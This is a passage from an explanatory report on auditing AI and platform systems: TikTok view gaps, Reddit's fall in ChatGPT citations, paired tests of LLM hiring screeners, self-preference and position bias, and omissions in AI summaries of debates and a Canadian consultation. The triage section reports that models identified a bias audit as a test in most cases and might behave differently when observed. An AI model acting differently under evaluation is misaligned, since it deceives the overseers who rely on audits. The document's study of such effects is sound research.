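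The uncertainty looks larger in plain view counts. Ibrahim and Girmay also fitted a model that compares videos of the same age from accounts of the same size. Converted from logarithms, its estimate is that pro-Trump videos got 2.3 times as many views as anti-Trump ones, with an interval from 0.9 to 6. For pro-Israel videos, the estimate is 1.6 times, with an interval from 0.45 to 5.4. Intervals of this type tend to be too narrow with so few accounts, and neither gap was close to significant under a stricter test. The finding of no significant difference is therefore compatible with anything from a disadvantage to a several-fold advantage. Views vary so much between accounts that even a twofold gap is hard to distinguish from chance.

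Demotion of single posts could also go undetected. If an account posts five videos that would each get 1,000 views, and TikTok demotes one to 10, the account's median is still 1,000. The model of individual videos doesn't solve this, because it estimates an average difference between the sides and can't identify which videos TikTok held back. Neither method would detect it if TikTok demoted political videos on both sides equally.

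The one clear difference was in how viewers reacted. Anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos got more likes, shares and saves per view, even when the researchers looked only at videos in English. This difference shows that a sample of this size can reveal a large effect. Ibrahim and Girmay think users may be mistaking an unusually engaged audience for a suppressed one, but they acknowledge that the reactions don't rule out suppression. For example, if TikTok showed a video only to the author's keenest followers, views would fall and the rate of likes would rise.

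### When an AI search engine stops citing a source

AI search engines don't publish view counts for the sources they retrieve. Outsiders count citations instead, by collecting many answers and recording which websites those answers link to.

*Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) is named for the way routine product decisions at AI companies gradually change what people learn about the world. A company may change which sources its system retrieves or which data it buys for training, or stop maintaining a source that other systems rely on. Nobody has to intend any harm, and users usually can't tell that anything has changed.

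The main example is Reddit. From 18 July to 7 August 2026, it received an average of 3.83 per cent of all citations in ChatGPT Search. From 14 to 17 August it received 0.52 per cent, a fall of 86 per cent. OpenAI had not announced any change. Someone who had posted a careful account of a drug's side effects on Reddit may have lost most of the readers who would have found it through ChatGPT, without having known that those readers existed.

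These figures come from Promptwatch, a company that tracks the visibility of brands in AI answers. *Reddit fell out of ChatGPT's citations, not out of the model* says they rest on millions of answers from ChatGPT's ordinary interface rather than its programming interface, which can give different results. But Promptwatch warned that a data-collection fault "cannot be ruled out", according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). A second analytics company, Brandlight, found that Reddit lost close to nine-tenths of its share of ChatGPT citations between 9 and 16 August, in data covering ten industries. This makes a fault in Promptwatch's software less likely and suggests that the cause lay in ChatGPT rather than in one industry's websites. However, the ten industries don't provide ten independent pieces of evidence about the cause, because all the data came from the same search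 engine.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows why ChatGPT began citing Reddit less. Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit's ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn't Fully Explained* describes a fall in two steps. On 8 August, the proportion of ChatGPT's background searches aimed at particular websites rose from 0.37 to 16.8 per cent in a day, and Reddit's share of citations fell from nearly 4 per cent to about 2.5 per cent. The steeper drop came on 14 August, after the proportion of such searches had been steady for six days. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, looked in ChatGPT's hidden system prompt for a new instruction to avoid Reddit and didn't find one. According to *The internet's most-cited source vanished from ChatGPT in four days*, a blog post by the marketing agency Something Inc., OpenAI told reporters that it doesn't set a fixed level of visibility for any site and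 that ChatGPT still cites Reddit.

A share can also fall because the total grows. On 8 August the average number of background searches per answer rose from 1.08 to 1.83. If the number of citations had risen in proportion, Reddit's share would have dropped from 3.83 to about 2.3 per cent without ChatGPT citing it any less often, which is close to the first step. Growth in the total can't plausibly explain the second step, because the total would have had to grow more than sevenfold in all. The published figures don't show how much the total grew. Counts of Reddit citations per thousand answers would show whether ChatGPT cited Reddit less often.

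A change at Google may have contributed to an earlier fall. In September 2025 Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations dropped from roughly 10 per cent to around 2 per cent, at about the time Google stopped letting automated tools fetch 100 search results at once. One analyst argued that companies supplying search results to OpenAI could no longer see the lower-ranked pages, where Reddit threads often appear. The analytics company Semrush thought this change was too small to explain the whole drop and suggested that OpenAI had also rebalanced its sources. If the analyst is right, people on Reddit lost readers in ChatGPT because Google changed a setting. OpenAI's decisions may not fully explain the August 2026 fall either, since Reddit's citations also fell that month by 11 per cent in Google's AI Overviews and 31 per cent in its AI Mode.

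AI systems can also keep citing a source after it has stopped processing corrections. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by the AI company xAI's models, appears not to have updated an article since 24 April 2026, according to Klonick and DiResta. In August, more than 13,000 corrections from users were stuck "in review", in a queue that apparently no person or model was checking. AI systems still went on citing it, an estimated 356,000 times. The users who sent those corrections were in much the same position as a tenant whose email never leaves a low-priority class, but the errors they reported were also reaching users of other companies' products.

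Klonick and DiResta's example from training data is more speculative. Google bid $10 million for the internal records of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, including about 100 million emails. Working companies rarely sell such records, so models may learn about business operations mainly from companies that failed. The sale wasn't final when Klonick and DiResta wrote, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how Google would use the data.

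Citation counts are also an imperfect measure of who is heard. *Reddit fell out of ChatGPT's citations* points out that a model may have learned from Reddit during training and repeat what people wrote there without linking to it. The writers then influence the answer but get no credit and no visitors. An average over many questions can also hide large differences between them. *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* (Mohanadasan, 2026) describes a search later in August in which ChatGPT went to a single Reddit forum, looked back ten years and gave that forum six of its eight citations, even though Reddit's average share fell to about one citation in 190 that month.

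## Controlled tests of models that choose between people

Counts of views and citations can show that one group of people reaches fewer readers than another, but they seldom show why. A researcher who can submit items to a system can get closer to the cause with a paired test, which compares how the system treats two items that differ in only one feature.

### From job applications to language models

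Economists use paired tests to study discrimination by employers. In an experiment published in 2007, Carlsson and Rooth sent Swedish employers job applications that were identical except for the name, which sounded either Swedish or Arab. If one kind of name gets more replies than chance would explain, the employers must be reacting to the name.

The housing office could test its assistant in the same way. Suppose the office submits 1,000 old complaints twice each, once under an English name and once under a Polish one. The assistant tags both copies "urgent" in 500 cases and neither copy in 400. Only the other 100, where the two copies got different tags, can help show whether the assistant favors one name. If it were merely inconsistent, each name would get the urgent tag in about 50 of them. A split of 70 to 30 would then happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tests.

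Models are easier to test than employers. If each copy is submitted in a new session, the first can't affect the model's response to the second, and the test doesn't waste recruiters' time on fictitious applicants. But the office still needs 1,000 different complaints, because submitting one complaint 1,000 times would be pseudoreplication, as in the pooled TikTok data.

A paired test also detects only the effect of the feature the researcher changed, so a test that changes only names misses proxies such as wording. To find out whether the assistant marks people down for writing in a second language, the office would have to change the wording while keeping the facts and the name the same.

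### Offers written by people and by models

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, borrowed the design of the Swedish experiment but changed who had written the text. They collected 109 product descriptions from a shopping site, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia, all written by people. Five language models then wrote their own version of each. For products, the models worked from a list of facts that GPT-4 had extracted from the human description. For papers, they worked from the full text without its abstract and had to match the original abstract's length.

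The same five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) then acted as assistants. They received unlabelled human-written and machine-written descriptions of the same item and had to recommend one product to buy, one paper for a literature review or one film to purchase. Newer systems have long since overtaken all five models, so the results describe an earlier generation.

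Thirteen research assistants made the same kind of choice, also without knowing who had written the texts. They judged only the versions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Item | Author of the machine text | People who chose it | Models that chose it | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 |
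| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

The product test resembles a purchasing agent's work, but the models only chose between two descriptions and did not browse, compare prices or pay. If real agents chose like this, a shopkeeper who wrote her own listings would lose customers to a competitor who paid for a chatbot, and neither she nor the customers would know why. Laurito and his co-authors call this cost a "gate tax".

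### Whether the machine's text was simply better

Models write clearly, and a good assistant might reasonably prefer a clearer description. Laurito and colleagues therefore count a preference for machine-written text as bias only to the extent that it is stronger in models than in people.

This is a good answer for products. People chose the human description about two times in three, so the models' preference for GPT-4's version did not reflect what ordinary readers valued. The answer works less well for papers and films, where people also leaned towards GPT-4's text, so some of the models' preference may be a response to better writing. For GPT-3.5's film summaries, the models' preference was no stronger than people's.

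The comparison also rests on only six research assistants for each type of item, and Laurito and colleagues call it preliminary. The assistants could say that they had no preference, while the models had to choose. The film test has a further flaw: the models wrote their summaries from the title and year alone, so these could differ from Wikipedia's in plot details as well as style.

Yu (2025), in a letter to the journal titled *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objected to the word "identity" because the models never saw a label. They may have reacted to a style of writing without recognising another model as the author. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, accepted that description but argued that the harm is the same. The human and machine texts described the same product, so a model that treats style as evidence about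 the product is mistaken. Kulveit and colleagues added that if machine text is more effective only with machines, that is the risk they set out to study.

Their argument is sound for products and for the tenant's email, since the mould is equally bad however well the tenant describes it. It is weaker for research papers, where a clear abstract may reflect careful work. The human judges can't settle that case, because a model might notice a real merit, such as completeness, that a tired research assistant misses. For the person who goes unheard, Yu's distinction mainly affects the remedy, because a seller can, with some effort, imitate a style but can't change who she is.

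### Which item the model reads first

Some models tend to pick whichever item comes first, and this can hide a preference. Suppose that a model picks the first text in 80 per cent of comparisons, whatever the content. In the other 20 per cent it chooses by content, and picks the machine-written text nine times in ten. If the researcher shows every pair in both orders, the machine-written text wins 40 per cent of comparisons because of its position and 18 per cent because of its content. The total of 58 per cent looks like a mild preference, although the model picks the machine-written text 90 per cent of the time when it chooses by content.

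Researchers can tell whether content or position decided a choice by showing the model the same two texts again in the opposite order. Content decided if the model picks the same text both times, and position decided if it picks whichever text is in the same place. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, sorted the public records of Laurito's experiment this way. In the 27 runs that recorded positions, order decided the choice for a median of 40 per cent of items, and in one run for 84 per cent. Llama took the first text 92 per cent of the time in one product run, while GPT-3.5 took the second about 90 per cent of the time in a film run.

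The order of candidates also affects newer models' choices. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four open-weight models on pairs of resumes in which one candidate had more of the relevant qualifications. All four picked the stronger resume more often when it came second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra picked it less than half the time when it came first, though they could also declare a tie, so they didn't necessarily pick the weaker candidate the rest of the time. When the models chose from four resumes, they picked the strongest most often when it came last.

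*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found the opposite in five other models, which moved the first-listed of four candidates up by an average of 0.11 places. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) tested models as judges of summaries and found that larger models tended to prefer the last summary and smaller ones the first. An auditor therefore has to measure the effect of order in the particular model before correcting for it.

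Swapping the order of candidates keeps position from skewing an experiment's averages, but a real applicant appears in one place on one list. If an employer's software always lists applications by time of arrival or by surname, the same kinds of people will keep getting the worse position. With two candidates, the employer can run both orders and call it a tie if the model's choice changes. Running every order would take 24 runs with four candidates and far too many with fifty.

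Scoring each application separately avoids the problem, but the results depend on how fine the scale is. In a test by Roy and colleagues, the model MiniMax-M3 gave a software engineer's resume an average of 72.0 out of 100. The score fell to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when they added three desirable ones. When asked for a yes or no, the model shortlisted every version every time, so an auditor who recorded only those answers would have concluded that qualifications made no difference.

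### Resumes written by the screening model

Many job applicants now write their resumes with the kind of model that employers use to read them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether a screening model favours its own writing. They took 2,245 resumes that people had written before chatbots were common and had models write a new opening summary for each, based on the rest of the resume. They then gave the screening model two summaries of the same person, one written by a human and one by the model itself, in random order, and asked it to pick the stronger one.

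This design holds the candidate constant, but one summary can still be better written than the other. Xu and his co-authors told the models to match the usual length of the human summaries. They then adjusted statistically for word length, tone, grammar and how closely each summary matched the rest of the resume. Separately, 18 people judged samples of the pairs without knowing who had written which summary.

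After the statistical adjustment, the five largest models had self-preference scores between 67 and 82 per cent. The score is the probability that a model picks its own summary minus the probability that it picks the human-written one, so GPT-4o's 82 per cent means it would pick its own 91 times in 100. The three models in the human check also kept choosing their own summaries when the human judges preferred the applicant's. This evidence is more convincing, because the statistical adjustment covers only qualities that software can measure, but it comes from three judges per comparison, who read 30 pairs each.

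The researchers then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each pool contained two versions of five candidates, one with the human summary and one with the screening model's, and the model chose four of the ten for interview. Versions with the model's summary were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation, with the widest gap in business jobs such as sales and accounting. If these percentages are ratios of the two success rates, as the wording suggests, those versions took an average of 2.2 to 2.5 of the four places, compared with the two expected without bias.

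Real employers don't receive every application in two versions, and the differences between real candidates would be larger and might matter more than style. The simulation also had no applicants who used a different model from the employer's, so it can't show that the advantage came from matching the employer's model. Any capable model might have given the same advantage.

Other results suggest that much of the advantage comes from using any model. When Xu and colleagues compared summaries written by different models, GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own, and Llama showed little preference either way. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own by 12 to 15.5 per cent after adjustment. But when the researchers adjusted using human judgements of quality instead, they found no significant self-preference in any of the three.

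Żatuchin reached a similar conclusion about Laurito's five models. He first estimated how attractive each model's text was to all five judges, and how much each judge liked machine text in general. He then checked whether models chose their own text more often than those two facts would predict. They did so by 1.9 percentage points, well within the range of chance, and the experiment would probably have detected a difference of 3.4 points. If he had treated every single choice as independent, the same data would have looked highly significant. (Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI describes brands, and he declares this interest.)

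Xu and his co-authors tried two remedies. The first was an instruction not to consider or guess whether a person or an AI had written the text. The second was a majority vote among the screening model and two very small models with little or no self-preference.

| Screening model | Self-preference at first | With the instruction | With the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
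| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

A panel can lower this bias score without judging candidates any better, so the vote may not be the better remedy it appears to be. Two members who tossed coins would outvote the screening model a quarter of the time, which alone would halve its score (from 82 to 41 per cent for GPT-4o). Much of the improvement may therefore come from diluting the screening model's judgement. The comparison measures only bias, so an employer would also need to check whether the panel was worse at recognising strong candidates.

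### Newer models and the effect of labels

Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on newer models in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*. Eleven models wrote cover letters for fifty candidates in each of ten jobs, and nine of the eleven also scored the letters from 1 to 10. The test shows which models' text the newer screeners prefer, but not whether they still prefer machine text to human text, because models wrote all the letters.

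For the same candidate and job, letters written by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above the average, while those written by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, scored 0.53 points below it. Most of this difference disappeared when the screener also had the candidate's CV, and the top model's advantage fell to 0.12 points. Some screeners slightly favoured letters they had written themselves. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points higher, but Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no such preference.

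Small differences in score can still change who makes the shortlist. Pagan and colleagues gave the 25 strongest candidates for each job, judged by CV alone, letters written by one model, and gave the 25 weaker candidates letters written by another. In the worst of the 110 possible combinations, about two of the 25 strong candidates lost their places because of the mismatch. Noise in the scoring would have displaced roughly two more even if everyone had used the same model. Real applicants wouldn't divide so neatly, so the effect in practice should usually be smaller.

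Pagan and his co-authors worry that applicants who can't pay will have to use the small laptop models. This seems doubtful while companies offer free versions of their chatbots, but the disadvantage would be hard to notice. The applicant sees only a rejection, the employer doesn't know who used which tool, and the demographic bias audits that several jurisdictions require for hiring tools wouldn't test for it. The cause is easier to identify, because measurable features of the letters explained most of the difference between writers. One such feature was similarity in content to the job advertisement, which all nine screeners favored. An applicant who writes without a chatbot could presumably gain something by echoing the advertisement.

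Nobody appears to have repeated Laurito's full comparison, with human judges, on the leading models of 2026. Related tests have produced conflicting results. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, models preferred machine-written summaries to human ones, especially when the two shared little wording. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) tested literary style and found that models had no preference when the authors were hidden, choosing the AI's text about half the time.

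The models chose the literary text only about 40 per cent of the time when the researchers correctly labelled it as AI-written, but just over 60 per cent of the time when they falsely labelled it as human. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) also found that models gave higher scores to texts under a human name than under a model's. An applicant who admits to using a chatbot might therefore lose the advantage gained from the chatbot's style. Pagan and his co-authors leave the effect of compulsory disclosure in hiring to future work.

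### Names in hiring and emergency triage

Vohra and Ravikiran applied the original kind of paired test, which varies names, to hiring, lending and emergency medicine. In each field, they gave each of 12 profiles 40 different names, chosen to signal race and gender. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored each profile from 1 to 5 and made a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to escalate a patient's case. The models also ranked candidates in groups of four.

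None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, 36 tests would produce about two false alarms. Names that signalled a Black applicant scored slightly higher than those that signalled a white one, but the difference of 0.047 points was not significant after the correction.

A model may behave differently if it detects a test. When the four candidates in a ranking were identical except for their names, the models ranked them equally every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models called it, unprompted, a fairness or bias test in 89 per cent of cases. They also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the equal ranks may reflect the matching profiles rather than an attempt to conceal bias.

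Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the test. They mixed profiles of different quality and arranged them so that each racial group appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position. No single request looked like an audit, and only 2 per cent of the models' unprompted answers identified it as one. In a side experiment with reworded instructions, applications with names signalling a Black applicant seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but those names had by chance been put on weaker applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the gap shrank to 0.01.

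The ranking result is much more certain for hiring than for medicine. After the researchers collected extra data on hiring, they could rule out an average penalty of more than about 0.05 places. They had less data on emergency triage and could have missed a penalty of up to 0.23 places, equivalent to nearly one patient in four dropping a place because of a name. A penalty of that size would matter little in a department that treats everyone within the hour, but in a queue that never clears it could affect who waits until the next day.

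This test also used twelve written cases instead of real patients, and only names distinguished the groups. Real patients describe their symptoms in their own words, and a model that ignores names might still respond to dialect. There seem to be no similar tests of AI that sorts email or customer-service requests, even though an office with an archive of old complaints could run one cheaply.

A model can also treat individuals arbitrarily when the average difference between groups is zero. Roy and his co-authors put Indian surnames on their resumes and found no significant difference between names associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes and other names. But when an IT resume lacked two required qualifications, GPT-OSS-120B scored it 55 for "Pooja Nadar", whose surname was in the disadvantaged group, and 78 for "Pooja Duraisamy". In other cases the disadvantaged group scored higher,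 so the differences cancelled out in the average. The researchers picked these examples after seeing the results, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often this happens, but a real applicant with the lower score could miss an interview because of her surname.

### Four job boards in daily use

All these experiments use prompts and candidates that researchers put together. Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, tested systems that people depend on, the four largest job boards in China, with more than 100 million active job seekers a month. They registered pairs of fictitious workers who wanted the same kind of job in the same city and differed only in their stated gender and a matching first name. Then they recorded which jobs each board recommended. Here the job seeker is the reader, and the ranking determines which employers' advertisements she sees.

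The gaps were small, but the sample was large enough to measure them precisely. Jobs recommended to women paid 0.2 per cent less, required 0.9 per cent less experience and were 1 per cent less likely to come from companies with more than 1,000 workers. Their advertisements contained 0.07 standard deviations more stereotypically female language. Women more often saw words such as "patient" and "careful" and requirements about face or figure, while "leadership" and "work under pressure" appeared more often in advertisements that only men saw.

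The gaps are small mainly because the man and the woman in each pair saw 87.6 per cent of the same advertisements. Shared advertisements can't contribute to a pay gap, so the whole 0.2 per cent must come from the other 12.4 per cent, where the jobs shown to women paid roughly 1.6 per cent less.

Xu's simulation found an advantage of up to 60 per cent, but it tested a different kind of change from Zhang and Kuhn's study, so comparing them doesn't show that simulations exaggerate or that real systems are fairer. Xu and his co-authors rewrote the text that the model had to judge, while Zhang and Kuhn changed a name and a gender setting. Vohra and Ravikiran changed only names in a laboratory test and found little or no difference. The type of choice also matters, because a slight preference decides the outcome when a model must pick one of two near-identical summaries, whereas a long list of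 recommendations has room for almost everything.

The live test also let the researchers follow the system over time. The gaps appeared before the fictitious workers had clicked on anything or any recruiter had seen them, so the boards must have been using the stated gender itself, which Chinese law allows. The workers then applied for the top ten recommended jobs in several rounds over six weeks. The gap in stereotypically female language grew, which suggests that the boards were learning from the applications, and there were signs that they also learned from recruiters' reactions. Following the recommendations may therefore help to narrow later ones.

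This design also leaves out proxies such as work history and wording, so the total difference between what men and women see may be larger than Zhang and Kuhn measured. They also point out that statistics on job applications can mislead if recommendations differ by gender. Women may seem to choose lower-paid or stereotypically female work when they simply saw different advertisements from men.

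## Comparing AI summaries with what people said

A job board shows whole advertisements, so Zhang and Kuhn could list exactly what each fictitious worker saw. A summary contains no whole items, so to find out who is missing, someone has to go back to what people wrote and check whether the summary includes it.

Most checks test whether the source supports each sentence of the summary, which catches invented claims but misses omissions. Suppose that ninety tenants write to the housing office, sixty about bin collections and thirty about damp, and the morning digest reads: "Many tenants are unhappy with bin collections. Several want a second weekly round." Both sentences are true and would pass the check, but the digest leaves out all thirty tenants who wrote about damp.

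Precision is the share of a summary's content that the source supports, and recall is the share of the source's content that reaches the summary. The digest has perfect precision and poor recall. A summary has inclusion bias if its recall is systematically lower for some groups than for others. Steen and Markert, who studied news summaries, distinguish this from hallucination bias, where a model systematically misreports what members of some groups said.

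### Standard scores and the missing speaker

Standard scoring software also handles omission badly. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) shows this with a toy debate in which John wants to spend more money on doughnuts, Paul thinks that would be a waste, and Ringo wants pastries instead. The researchers scored four summaries of the debate with two common measures. ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring words a summary shares with its source, and BERTScore uses embeddings to match words by meaning.

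| Summary | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore, whole debate | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's views swapped | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Honest paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The summary that leaves Ringo out scores higher on both standard measures than a paraphrase that includes everyone. An office that chose its summariser by these measures could end up with one that closely copies people's wording but leaves some people out.

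The last column shows the researchers' remedy. A second model reads only the summary and writes down what each speaker apparently said. Software compares each reconstruction with the real speech and averages the results. If the summary omits Ringo, the model has nothing to reconstruct for him, so he scores 0 and the average falls by a third. But a paraphrase still loses a lot and scores only slightly higher than the summary without Ringo. The average would also make one missing person hard to notice in a longer debate, since dropping one speaker out of 25 lowers it by about 4 per cent, so the rest of the study looks at which speakers score low.

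### Speakers in the middle of a debate

Cunningham and colleagues used 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. They chose old debates because the Parliament stopped publishing official translations of its transcripts after that parliamentary term. Five models summarised each debate: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small open models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3. A sixth model, Qwen3, produced the reconstructions. Three people checked the reconstructions for 30 speakers and rated them accurate 96 per cent of the time.

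Most of the models' summaries underrepresented people who spoke in the middle of the debate. The table shows expected fidelity, calculated from the study's regression results. Fidelity is how closely the reconstruction matches the speech, on a scale from 0 to 1. "One step" means the model read the whole debate and summarised it directly.

| Model | First speaker, one step | Middle, one step | Last, one step | First speaker, in stages | Middle, in stages | Last, in stages |
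|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Claude Sonnet 4's one-step summaries represented a middle speaker less than two-fifths as faithfully as the first. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 left out many middle speakers entirely. GPT-5 also favoured early speakers, but much more mildly, and its summaries did not underrepresent middle speakers in particular. Newer models have replaced all five, and GPT-5's result suggests that the problem may be smaller in strong models.

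The researchers tried to correct the bias by adding the instruction "You must give equal attention to all speakers in your summary", but it had no significant effect on the bias in any model. With the instruction, GPT-5 became less faithful to all speakers, and by the same regression its figure for a middle speaker fell from 0.42 to 0.28.

Summarising in stages worked better, narrowing the gap between speakers in every model (right-hand side of the table). The model first summarised each speech separately, under headings such as the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments and any proposals. It then combined all the positions into one summary, all the arguments into another and so on, and finally merged these into a summary of the debate. Some of the narrowing came from giving early speakers less attention. With Haiku, the first speakers lost 0.09 while the middle speakers gained only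 0.03.

Skipping the middle stage can make fidelity more uneven across speakers. When Phi-4 summarised each speech and then merged the summaries directly, its expected fidelity for the last speaker rose from 0.19 to 0.55, while the figure for middle speakers stayed at 0.08. An office that adopts a staged method therefore still has to test the version it uses.

In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) found that article order had no significant effect on quality or fairness when 13 open models summarised sets of news articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. Each set was under 5,000 words, which may have left less text in the middle for the models to overlook. The researchers also scored the political balance of the whole summary, so a summary could appear balanced even if it left out one article from each side. In their tests, mid-sized models were often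 fairer than the largest ones, and instructions to be fair helped some models but not others.

### Language and party

In the parliamentary study, AI summaries were less faithful to speakers whose languages have less text online. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much text the models had learned from in each language by counting its Wikipedia articles. The gap remained when the models worked from official English translations, although the researchers had expected it to disappear. Summarizing in stages mostly didn't help either.

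One possible cause is the Parliament's practice of translating some languages through a third one, which can lose detail before any model processes the text. Another is the scoring method. To score a Latvian speech, for example, the software has to compare Latvian with English, and embedding models are less reliable in smaller languages, so a speaker could get a low score even if the summary was good. The researchers acknowledge both problems, and they had few speeches in the smallest languages. Bilingual readers could check a sample. Speaking order mattered more than language.

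Summaries by the two Claude models represented left-of-centre parties better than others. Phi-4 initially left out so many speakers that the researchers couldn't measure any difference between parties, but the same pattern appeared once summarising in stages had reduced the effect of speaking order. The gap was mainly in recall, meaning that more of what left-of-centre speakers said reached the summary (inclusion bias). The models did not clearly misreport other speakers more often.

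The party comparison adjusted for speaking order but not for the length, language or style of the speeches, so it doesn't prove that the models favoured left-wing opinions. If left-of-centre speakers made more concrete proposals, for example, a summariser that selects proposals would include more of what they said. A paired test could separate these explanations by reversing a speaker's opinion and leaving the rest of the speech unchanged.

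### Coverage in Canada's AI consultation

Politicians left out of an AI summary of a parliamentary debate have press offices to publicize their views. A member of the public who answers a government consultation usually has only that written response, and may never learn whether an official read it.

Canada's 2025–26 consultation on its national AI strategy drew more than 64,600 responses to 26 questions from 11,383 people. The department in charge used several language models to sort the responses, had staff review the results at several stages, and used the reviewed results to help draft its report. Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, downloaded the original responses and compared those in English with the official six-sentence summaries of two topics, education and public trust. The audit covers 5,253 responses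 from 2,861 people, 2,392 of whom answered on both topics.

Mahajan uses "participatory provenance" to mean a record of what happens to each response when a summary is made. The framework has four parts. A coverage score measures how close each response is to the summary. A distance measure compares all the responses, as a group, with the summary. A statistical analysis tests whether features of a response, such as brevity, predict low coverage. The last part counts how many of the participants' key phrases appear in the summary.

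To calculate coverage, software turns each response and each summary sentence into an embedding and measures the angle between them. The cosine of that angle is 1 when two texts point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. Then

coverage of response i = the largest of cos(eᵢ, s₁), cos(eᵢ, s₂), …, cos(eᵢ, s₆)

where eᵢ is the embedding of the response and s₁ to s₆ are those of the six sentences. If the tenant's email scored 0.31, 0.58 and 0.22 against a three-sentence digest, its coverage would be 0.58. Only the best match counts, because a person needs to appear in only one sentence.

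Mean coverage was 0.514 for education and 0.533 for trust. For comparison, Mahajan drew six responses at random, treated them as the summary, and repeated this 2,000 times. These random summaries averaged 0.565 for education and 0.579 for trust, so the official ones scored 9.1 and 8.0 per cent lower.

Mahajan then classed a response as excluded if its coverage was more than one standard deviation below the mean. By this measure, 16.9 per cent of responses on education and 15.3 per cent on trust were excluded. Software had also grouped the responses by similar content, and the excluded ones were concentrated in a few groups.

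| Topic | Group | Responses | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |
| Education | Critique of educational technology implementation | 173 | 78.6% |
| Trust | Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 50.2% |
| Education | Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 40.3% |
| Education | Holistic education and community engagement | 304 | 34.5% |
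| Trust | Rejection of AI and its implications | 321 | 33.0% |
| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Education | Workforce skills for digital economy | 335 | 0.0% |
| Trust | Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.0% |

Mahajan concludes that the summaries left out dissent and "manufactured" a consensus.

### What the coverage scores can support

The overall exclusion rates are almost useless for judging the summaries, but it is useful to know who was excluded. A person counts as excluded if their coverage is more than one standard deviation below the mean, and in any bell-shaped distribution about 16 per cent of cases fall that low. If the department had written a summary that doubled everyone's coverage, the cut-off would have doubled too, and the same people would have counted as excluded.

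The comparison with random responses is more informative, but it favours the random responses. They come from people answering the same questions in everyday language, and embeddings reflect style as well as content, so a response may match others well partly because it sounds like them. Each response also joins up to three answers, so six responses can contain more points than six sentences. Mahajan describes a check in which a model rewrites the official summary in a neutral style, but the article's results do not include the rewritten version's score. A summary of the same length written by a person without AI would have been a better comparison.

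The difference is also less certain than the article suggests. Mahajan puts the probability of scoring this low by chance below 0.1 per cent. But both official summaries scored about 2.1 standard deviations below the random average, and in a bell-shaped distribution nearly 2 per cent of random draws would do as badly. On the distance measure, the official summary on trust was only 0.8 standard deviations worse than the random average, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

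The key phrases are even weaker evidence. About 77 per cent of the phrases in the education summary came from participants, but only 13 per cent of the participants' phrases reached the summary. Any short, accurate summary would show this pattern, although Mahajan calls it inconsistent with "good-faith compression". If an official made a summary by picking 30 of the participants' 2,272 phrases at random, all 30 would come from participants, but the summary would contain only about 1 per cent of the participants' phrases.

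The differences between groups are too large to dismiss in this way. Mean coverage was 0.309 for the most distrustful group and 0.648 for the group about building public trust. Response length explains little of this gap, since the shortest fifth of responses scored only about 0.04 lower than the rest after adjustment. The ranking of the groups also stayed the same when Mahajan moved the cut-off.

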